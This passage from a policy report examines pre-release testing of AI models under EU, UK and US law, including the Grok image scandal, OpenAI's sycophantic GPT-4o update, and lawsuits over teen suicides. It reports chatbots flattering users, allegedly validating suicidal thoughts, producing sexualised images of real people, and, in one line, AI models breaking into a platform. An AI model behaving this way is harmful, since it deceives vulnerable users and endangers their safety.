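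Opposition also differed between the two countries. Chinese companies won concessions during the comment period on the April 2023 draft, and they could accept the final rule. India's advisory took effect immediately, so objections came afterwards and in public, from people the government was trying to attract as investors. Chinese critics object too, but more quietly. In 2025, a group of legal scholars called in *Science* for more "transparent, efficient, and workable" regulation. Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can fully verify the detailed submissions they demand, and nobody outside the system can check.

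A democracy can run an approval regime, as the FDA's record with medicines shows. On March 4, Chandrasekhar described the rule as applying to a few large platforms. It would have been much easier to defend if the ministry had written it that way and attached a test.

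## The European Union and Britain: duties on model makers and the Grok investigations

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess their most powerful models but not to wait for permission to release them. This makes it stricter than the Washington pledges and looser than China's filing system. Britain has a highly regarded government testing institute but no law requiring developers to work with it. In January 2026, regulators in both places opened investigations into Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, under older laws on online platforms.

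### What the AI Act requires of a model's maker

The Act treats a model separately from the products that companies build on it. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the maker of a general-purpose model must record how it trained and tested the model, including the test results, and give this record on request to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models. A maker that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, weights included, is exempt from this duty unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

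Models with systemic risk also carry heavier duties. The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, covers risks that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely, with serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act uses computing power as a rough proxy for this. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the Act presumes a model has the necessary capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of training computation is

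C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of pieces of text in the training data. The 6 covers about two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, so C is about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. A model with 70 billion weights and the same training data would come to about 6.6 × 10^24 and fall below it.

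A developer can also train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with far less computation. The Commission can therefore designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers plan their computing budgets before training starts, so the notice can arrive months before launch.

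Article 55 requires the maker of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The maker must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The article does not specify when to run these tests, though the Act's preamble calls for them particularly before the model first goes on the market. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

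A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories promised to do, and sends it to the AI Office. For each model it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other risks. The company sets the limit on acceptable risk and may release the model only if the risk stays within it. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is no riskier than one already on the market that has passed such an assessment, or the company can't find anyone qualified.

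The results go into a model report, along with the company's reasons for thinking the release acceptable. The company must get the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the office believes the company is improving the report in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days, provided the company sends an interim version at once. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release, which would have missed even the extended deadline by a day. Unlike a published model card, the Code's report goes to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

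The AI Act does not require any authority to approve a model before release. It also has no waiting period, so a company can launch a model the same day it sends its report. America's 1938 drug law, by comparison, gave officials 60 days to object to a new drug.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

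### High-risk systems and the Digital Omnibus

The Act's "high-risk" category depends on what a system is for and is separate from systemic risk. It covers tools that sort job applications, mark exams or assess creditworthiness, as well as AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as lifts. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model will need a conformity assessment for the tool, whatever tests the model's maker has run. A general chatbot usually falls outside the category.

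In most cases the provider certifies its own system by checking it against the Act's requirements, as the European Commission's *Article 43* explains. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, must be assessed by an outside body if the provider has not fully applied official standards. AI in a regulated product follows the assessment procedure for that product, which may involve an outside inspector. A provider that substantially modifies its system must repeat the assessment.

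None of this applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules by at least a year but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on makers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
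| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) | High-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit |
| August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027) | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Officially, the rules were delayed because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards and governments were late in setting up national authorities. Companies would have had to prove compliance without knowing exactly what was required. The Omnibus also confirms that a type of system already on the market when the rules begin can generally stay there without an assessment until its design changes significantly. US drug law exempted existing products in a similar way in 1938. For software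 that changes every few weeks, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which changes regulators count as significant.

### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The Commission's original April 2021 proposal contained no duties for general-purpose models. It sorted AI by intended purpose, as European product law usually does, and a model that can both write poems and screen job applicants has no single purpose. Member governments had begun drafting text on general-purpose AI before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but they left most of the details for later. *TIME* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials in 2022, arguing that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk.

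In June 2023, after ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament voted to impose duties on model makers. ChatGPT's launch doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event because it caused no sudden harm, but it made a gap in the bill obvious even to people who had never read it.

The duties nearly disappeared that November, when France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow their own codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the danger came from how people use AI and that heavy rules on the technology would hold back European companies. France and Germany each had a developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, campaigned against strict rules. In December 2023 negotiators agreed to keep binding duties, limit the heavier ones to models with systemic risk,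 and leave the details to a code of practice. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause, saying that unclear and overlapping rules would make it harder to compete. The Trump administration had also objected to the Code. The Commission refused, and the duties on new models took effect that August. In November the Commission proposed the delay to the high-risk rules.

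The duties on model makers probably survived because they required less new work. The leading developers already tested their models and wrote safety frameworks, and by August 2025 they had a finished Code to follow. Makers of hiring and credit tools were still waiting for their standards.

### The AI Office's first months with enforcement powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the AI Office described "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice. It had held these talks with developers for a year and expected, if anything, to intensify them.

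No fine, recall or compulsory evaluation under these powers appears to have become public by early December. The AI Office's talks with developers are private, so it may have persuaded one to run more tests or add a safeguard without outsiders knowing. American chemical regulators had this kind of informal influence when companies withdrew notices after officials hinted at controls. Auditors could count those withdrawals, but the AI Office's talks leave no comparable public record.

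The office also has few staff. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise an open letter calling for firm enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. She thought the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years.

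Enforcement could also provoke political retaliation. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate. By contrast, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained of Europe's "silence" after OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

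### Grok and the duty to assess before launch

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit pictures on the site with Grok. People replied to women's photographs by asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok often posted the result in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and counted people in underwear or swimwear, so the total includes many pictures that are not pornographic.

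European law already required X to assess such a feature before launching it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their service every year, and again before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. These duties apply to the product people use, including its filters and the ease of posting an image, so they cover problems that a test of the model alone would miss.

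The Commission opened a formal investigation into X on January 26, 2026, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It suspects that X did not properly assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and did not send the Commission the special report required before such a launch. If the Commission proves its case, it can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

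Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had opened its own investigation two weeks earlier. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, a platform must update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. Ofcom is examining whether X did so, and whether it took proper steps to keep illegal images away from users and remove them quickly. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide revenue. The Act mainly covers material that users share with each other, so Ofcom could examine images posted on X but had much less power over images that the separate Grok app made for a single user. In February the government promised to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

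X acted before either regulator reached a decision. On January 9 it limited image generation on the site to paying subscribers. The office of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, replied that X had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service. Five days later X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothes, and would block the generation of such images wherever they were illegal. In early February Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it still produced sexualised images in response to 45 of their first 55 requests. The result shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on a company's announcement of a fix and should test the product itself, as the American car regulator does with cars it buys from dealers.

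No final decision in either investigation appears to have been published by early December 2026. The duty to assess did not prevent the harm, because nothing obliged X to wait for a regulator to read an assessment, or even confirm that one existed. The duty does give the authorities a simpler case to prove, because they can ask for a dated document and don't have to show how much testing a careful company would have done.

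The AI Act's rules for models would not have filled this gap. Sexual images are not among the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, and in any case the Commission could not yet enforce the rules for models in January.

The scandal did change the Act, however. The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus two months earlier to lighten companies' obligations, and legislators added the new ban to it. Legislators had similarly added the testing clause to Copeland's drug bill after the deaths of 1937. The ban covers tools intended for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also covers any other AI system if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

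A provider can hardly know whether it meets that condition without trying to get past its own safeguards. The ban therefore in effect requires testing, though the text never mentions an assessment before release. It also carries larger fines than the duties on models, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. European Union lawmakers made an exception in the ban on child abuse material so that testers can lawfully check compliance. For AI built into the largest platforms, they kept the Digital Services Act's risk assessment as the regulator's starting point.

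### Why Britain tests models without a law

Britain set up AISI in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Sunak had argued against rushing to regulate a technology the government did not yet understand, and an institute could start work without a bill. When an MP asked about making pre-deployment testing compulsory, the AI minister replied that AISI evaluated models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested more than 30 (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*).

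AISI now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, while the AI Office's safety team has 38 people. Unlike the AI Office, AISI can't demand access to a model, so Anthropic was free to withhold Mythos 5.1 from it.

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After winning the election, it repeated the aim in vaguer terms in that July's King's Speech, which set out the new government's plans for legislation. No bill followed, and the *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. A witness complained in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that even the consultation on the bill had been delayed. The witness also expected the bill to be too narrow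 to deal with systems such as ChatGPT, since the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

Ministers have meanwhile relied on Britain's existing regulators. Asked in April about compulsory independent assessments, Narayan (2026) said in *Artificial Intelligence* that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. For example, a medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking. This makes sense for a diagnostic tool, but no existing regulator is responsible for deciding whether a new general-purpose model is safe enough to release.

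Ministers could cite the Grok case in defence of the existing system. In a Commons exchange that May, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, an MP asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach, and the minister replied that a number of the Grok incidents were already illegal. That is true, but the law on intimate images does little to address models that can break into computer networks.

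In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation, with duties proportionate to each system's risks and stronger independent oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government replied on November 20, again emphasising the existing regulators. Breese (2026) had reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go.

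Two days before that reply, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British law. Among other things, it found no legal power to examine models or stop a dangerous one, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no controls on companies' internal use of their models. A law that filled all of these gaps would go well beyond the EU's.

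### Burnham's preference for international principles

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave his answer to a committee of senior MPs on November 30. He read from a letter AISI had sent him, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development.

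*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the principles that Prime Minister Burnham wants other countries to agree to. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. Burnham hopes to turn these principles into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also offered AISI's help to companies and other governments, and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he will chair.

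Asked whether he would introduce an AI bill, Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first. Business Quarter reports that he is aiming for agreement at the November 2027 G20 summit and that the government has no timetable for a bill. But Burnham acknowledged that governments might need to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

A power to require tests could arrive sooner through a different law. In October the government proposed a late amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and health. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. A developer could come under the law if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.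 Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim, to find out how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. The government still has to consult industry and write secondary legislation, so the clause's practical reach is unsettled. Even on Smith's reading, it would protect essential services without creating a general duty to assess models before release.

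The government's main objection to acting alone is that Britain could lose access to the best models, nearly all of which come from the United States and China. Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds made this argument on the BBC on December 6, according to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026). He was responding to calls for a law to slow frontier AI, which would be a much heavier burden than a duty to test it.

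Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives a rough idea of the risk. Companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain's 7% can't be due to a law on frontier models, because it had none. The AI Act accounts for at most the EU's extra four percentage points, and the EU's privacy and competition rules may explain some of those. If Britain required the same model report as the EU, developers that already sell in the EU would have little extra work.

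## Consumer chatbots: the GPT-4o update and the lawsuits over suicides

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began sending ChatGPT's users an updated version of GPT-4o, then the app's standard model. By the weekend people were posting screenshots in which it praised absurd business plans and applauded a user for stopping medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on Monday. Four days later it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, an unusually frank account of how the update had got through. (Sycophancy is the usual term for a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear.)

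### How the update passed its checks

In training the April update, OpenAI graded answers partly with a new score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement when they rate answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others had each looked beneficial, but together had weakened the main score that kept flattery in check.

OpenAI first ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the results were mostly good. Its safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mainly with malicious users but included questions about suicide and health. The company also had tests for some kinds of misbehaviour by the model, such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

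OpenAI's in-house experts then talked to the model, as they do with each new model, in what the company calls a "vibe check". Some reported that it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

For the last check, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users liked the new version, but the trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured user approval, and training on user approval had helped cause the fault.

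OpenAI's release process did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company had researchers working on emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against the unease of a few experts. It relied on the metrics and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. It added a sycophancy test, planned an optional early-access phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even small updates. It hadn't announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

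A law that only required an assessment before release would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI carried out several. Requiring the company to write down in advance what its testers could veto might have stopped it. Monitoring after release worked well in this case, but only because users found the flattery funny and shared it. Users rarely share private conversations about suicide, so this kind of monitoring is likely to miss them.

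### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app in which users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used it for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court on October 22, 2024.

Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on chatbots that posed as real people and drew him into romantic and sexual conversations. She claimed that the design was defective and that the company had failed to warn parents. She also alleged that the founders had left their engineering jobs at Google because Google thought the technology too risky to launch, and that they had then offered it to children without adequate safeguards.

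Character Technologies asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words, or at least the public's right to receive them, as it protects films and video games. It also argued that the app was a service, not a product. Google argued that it had not built or run the app.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She made no finding about what had happened, because a judge at that stage assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a claim. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes her as rejecting the free-speech defence. That slightly overstates her ruling, because she wrote only that she was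 not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states, on undisclosed terms. No jury considered whether Character Technologies had tested its app adequately.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on August 26. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and gave him information that helped him to end his life. They also allege that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing cut the conversations short. (He died two weeks before the flattering update, so the suit concerns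 an earlier version of GPT-4o.)

Testing is central to the parents' case. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety work on GPT-4o into a week in May 2024 to launch ahead of Google. The *Washington Post* had also reported that schedule. The parents also allege that OpenAI tested the model's handling of self-harm with isolated questions rather than the long conversations that real users have.

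On the day of the suit, OpenAI conceded part of the second point in a blog post, writing that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could degrade in long ones. Even without any degradation, long use matters a great deal. Suppose a model gives one harmful reply in every 1,000, at random. It would score 99.9% on a test of single questions, but the chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 is

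1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or nearly two in three. If the safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, the chance is higher still.

In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately loosened its instructions on suicide before GPT-4o's launch, telling the model to keep talking where it had once been told to refuse. OpenAI denied liability in its answer that November. It blamed the death on misuse of ChatGPT, saying its terms barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to help more than 100 times and that his history of suicidal thoughts began before he used it. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post.

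No verdict appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so the claims about rushed testing remain allegations. More suits have followed, including seven that families and users filed against OpenAI in California on one day in November 2025.

### From the suits to the responses

The table counts the days from each suit to what companies and governments did next.

| Date | Event | Days after Garcia | Days after Raine |
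|---|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Character.AI announces new limits on content for minors and a reminder after an hour's use | 0 | |
| January 30, 2025 | California senator introduces SB 243 | 100 | |
| September 11, 2025 | Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies | 324 | 16 |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | 342 | 34 |
| October 13, 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | 356 | 48 |
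| October 27, 2025 | OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard tests before release | 370 | 62 |
| October 29, 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s | 372 | 64 |
| September 10, 2026 | California's governor signs further chatbot laws | 688 | 380 |

The order of events does not prove that the suits caused the changes. Character.AI cited questions from regulators and news reports when it shut minors out, and SB 243 was already far along in the legislature when the Raines sued. Still, OpenAI announced its parental controls one week after the suit, probably not by coincidence. The October 27 change matters most for pre-release assessment. OpenAI had long tested how its models respond to suicide and self-harm, and it now added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies to the tests for every future model. Companies had rarely responded to public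 criticism with more than published documents, but OpenAI expanded its testing while it was being sued.

In its inquiry, the FTC required Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they test for harm to children before and after deployment, but it did not require them to run any tests they had skipped. It used a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose, whereas its 2026 subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI concerned possible violations.

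### What the chatbot laws require

SB 243 applies to any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, including ChatGPT and Character.AI. LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could be misled, and to remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Operators may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report each year how many such referrals they have made.

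The law does not require the operator to test whether the protocol works. A company could publish a sensible protocol, never try it in a long conversation, and still comply. An earlier version of the bill would have required regular audits by an independent third party, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, but the final law does not require them. It does allow injured users to sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

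On the same day, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have banned companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of engaging in sexual conversation. A company can't judge what its chatbot is foreseeably capable of without testing it, so the bill would in effect have required an assessment. Newsom objected that it might end up banning minors from using chatbots altogether. His concern was reasonable, because a persistent user can get almost any language model to say almost anything.

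OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Three months after the veto, OpenAI and the bill's sponsor, the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, jointly backed a ballot measure that included independent safety audits (Common Sense Media, 2026). Other child-safety groups attacked the measure for its loopholes and for letting a company write its own rules, and the two partners dropped it in favour of legislation.

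Other states mostly followed SB 243. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counts eleven states with such laws by June 2026. Oregon and Washington, which passed their laws in March, went further than California by regulating designs that keep users engaged, according to *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026). *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (MultiState, 2026) lists the common requirements as reminders, crisis protocols and limits on what a chatbot may say to minors, none of which involves testing before release. In June New York's legislature passed a simpler rule that bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (Tech Times, 2026). Such a ban makes testing unnecessary for minors but does not protect adults.

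State attorneys general asked for more than the legislatures did. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies asking them to test every model for safety before release, publish the results before launch, and have recall procedures. They also asked the companies to let outsiders evaluate systems before release and publish their findings. The letter created no new duty, but its signatories can sue under existing consumer law.

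California then came closest to turning this into law. SB 1119, which its sponsors named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, passed the state senate 39 to 0 in May 2026 and the assembly on August 31, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Ten days later, Newsom signed a group of child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Adam's Law was very probably among them, because it had included such limits and Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) pictures Maria Raine at an event that day with one of the bill's authors.

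The June text gave operators until July 1, 2027 to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children. The bill digest that CalMatters reproduces is stricter. From that date, it requires operators to complete the assessment before they offer any new or substantially modified companion chatbot in the state. If the signed law keeps this wording, it requires a pre-release assessment of the product people use rather than the model behind it.

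For such an assessment, the June text would also require the operator to estimate how likely the chatbot is to cause physical, financial or severe psychological harm, consider different ages separately, and take account of data from actual use. The operator must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks. It does all this itself, and no authority has to approve the launch. Independent auditors check compliance every year, starting 180 days after the attorney general has written rules for them, and their reports are confidential. An intentional violation carries a fine of up to $15,000 per child.

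OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o too subtle to announce. If an existing product needs a new assessment only when it is "substantially" modified, an operator that took the same view of a similar update would skip the assessment. Regulators could prevent this by defining a substantial modification by its effect on the model's behaviour rather than by the developer's intentions.

Congress has moved more slowly. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, three weeks after the Raine suit. The House passed a package of child-safety measures in late June 2026, but the Senate's versions differed, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August a Senate committee advanced four bills covering chatbots and addictive design, and several senators called the House package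 "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. One of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, cleared the committee unanimously (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). A separate bill from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff would set up a federal framework for children's use of chatbots (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). None of these measures appears to have become law by early December.

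### Chatbots offered as therapy

American law already requires the government to review some chatbots before release. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and a new kind of device that carries real risk generally can't go on sale until the FDA has reviewed evidence that it is safe and effective. Software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle is exempt.

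Whether FDA reviews a product therefore depends almost entirely on the maker's stated purpose. FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) acknowledges that most mental health apps are sold as wellness products without any review. By November 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health.

That month the FDA's outside advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot, built on a large language model, to treat adults with major depression. The *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records the evidence they would want before sale. They said trials should enrol patients like those who would use the product, measure outcomes suited to the condition, and count both harmful events and the warning signs the chatbot missed. They doubted that comparing users with people on a waiting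 list would be good enough. For a version sold without a prescription, they wanted long trials run by independent investigators, and for children, large controlled trials run by specialists. They also wanted monitoring after release to collect the same kinds of data.

This assessment is far more demanding than anything in the state chatbot laws, but it wouldn't apply to ChatGPT. The meeting's chair said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The FDA requires a company to prove that its chatbot treats depression if the company tells patients it does, but requires nothing of a company whose general chatbot has the same conversations with millions of depressed people without claiming to treat them.

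The rule can even push the more careful product off the market. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that relied mainly on scripted replies, closed its app in June 2025 after reaching about 1.5 million people, while ChatGPT remained available. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, told the health news site *STAT* that the app closed largely because of the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation.

### Can lawsuits replace assessment before release?

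The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares lawsuits with safety rules set in advance. Lawsuits work well when companies understand their risks better than a regulator would, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after something has gone wrong. Rules set in advance work better when a company couldn't pay for all the harm it might do, or when it would often escape being sued.

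The chatbot cases favour lawsuits over required tests for risks that regulators don't foresee. No legislature required a test for sycophancy in April 2025, and a regulator who wrote a list of required tests in 2023 would probably have left it out. A court can ask afterwards what the company knew and whether it behaved reasonably, and can order it to hand over internal documents that no system card would contain. Lawsuits also don't delay product releases. OpenAI introduced parental controls 34 days after the Raines sued, and no statute has come close to that speed. A bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025 would extend this approach by making AI systems products under federal law, so that plaintiffs across the country could bring the kind of claim that Judge Conway allowed.

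Lawsuits give companies too little reason to prevent harm when many victims never sue or win. Suppose a harm costs $10 million and one victim in ten sues successfully. The company expects to pay $1 million per victim, so it has a financial reason to spend only up to that amount on preventing each harm, though prevention is worth $10 million to society. Courts can correct for this with punitive damages, and bad publicity adds to the company's losses. But the share of victims who sue and win is likely to be small for chatbots, because a family has to find private conversations and then prove that the chatbot, rather than an illness or something else in the person's life, caused the harm. OpenAI disputes causation in its defence in Raine.

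The two suits are a rough test of whether suing one company makes others more careful. Garcia's suit against Character Technologies does not seem to have made OpenAI, its larger competitor, protect minors in time. Her complaint was national news in October 2024. Adam Raine died 171 days later, and OpenAI launched parental controls only after his parents had sued it. Garcia's suit may not have looked relevant to OpenAI, which sold a general assistant rather than companionship, and Judge Conway had not yet ruled when Raine died.

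Settlements weaken the signal further. Garcia's case settled, so there is no ruling on how much testing a chatbot company owes a teenage user, and the next company has no standard to follow. Shavell's point about ability to pay hardly matters for a single death, because OpenAI could pay the damages many times over. But it matters a lot for the weapons and cyberattacks that frontier laws address, where the damage could exceed everything a developer owns and no later payment would repair it.

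Shavell thought it was often best to use both liability and regulation, and the evidence from chatbots supports him. A required assessment would provide a dated record of which harms the company foresaw and what it did about them, which the lawsuits have lacked. The June text of Adam's Law would let a child who suffers actual harm, or the child's parents, sue an operator that violated the law. Families bringing such a suit would no longer have to rely on newspaper reports about how long the company spent on testing.

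## California, New York and Illinois: from required testing to required disclosure

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their largest AI models and barred them from releasing any that posed an unreasonable risk of disaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require developers of the largest models to publish their own safety rules, follow them and report the results, but none of these laws forbids a release on safety grounds.

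### What SB 1047 would have required

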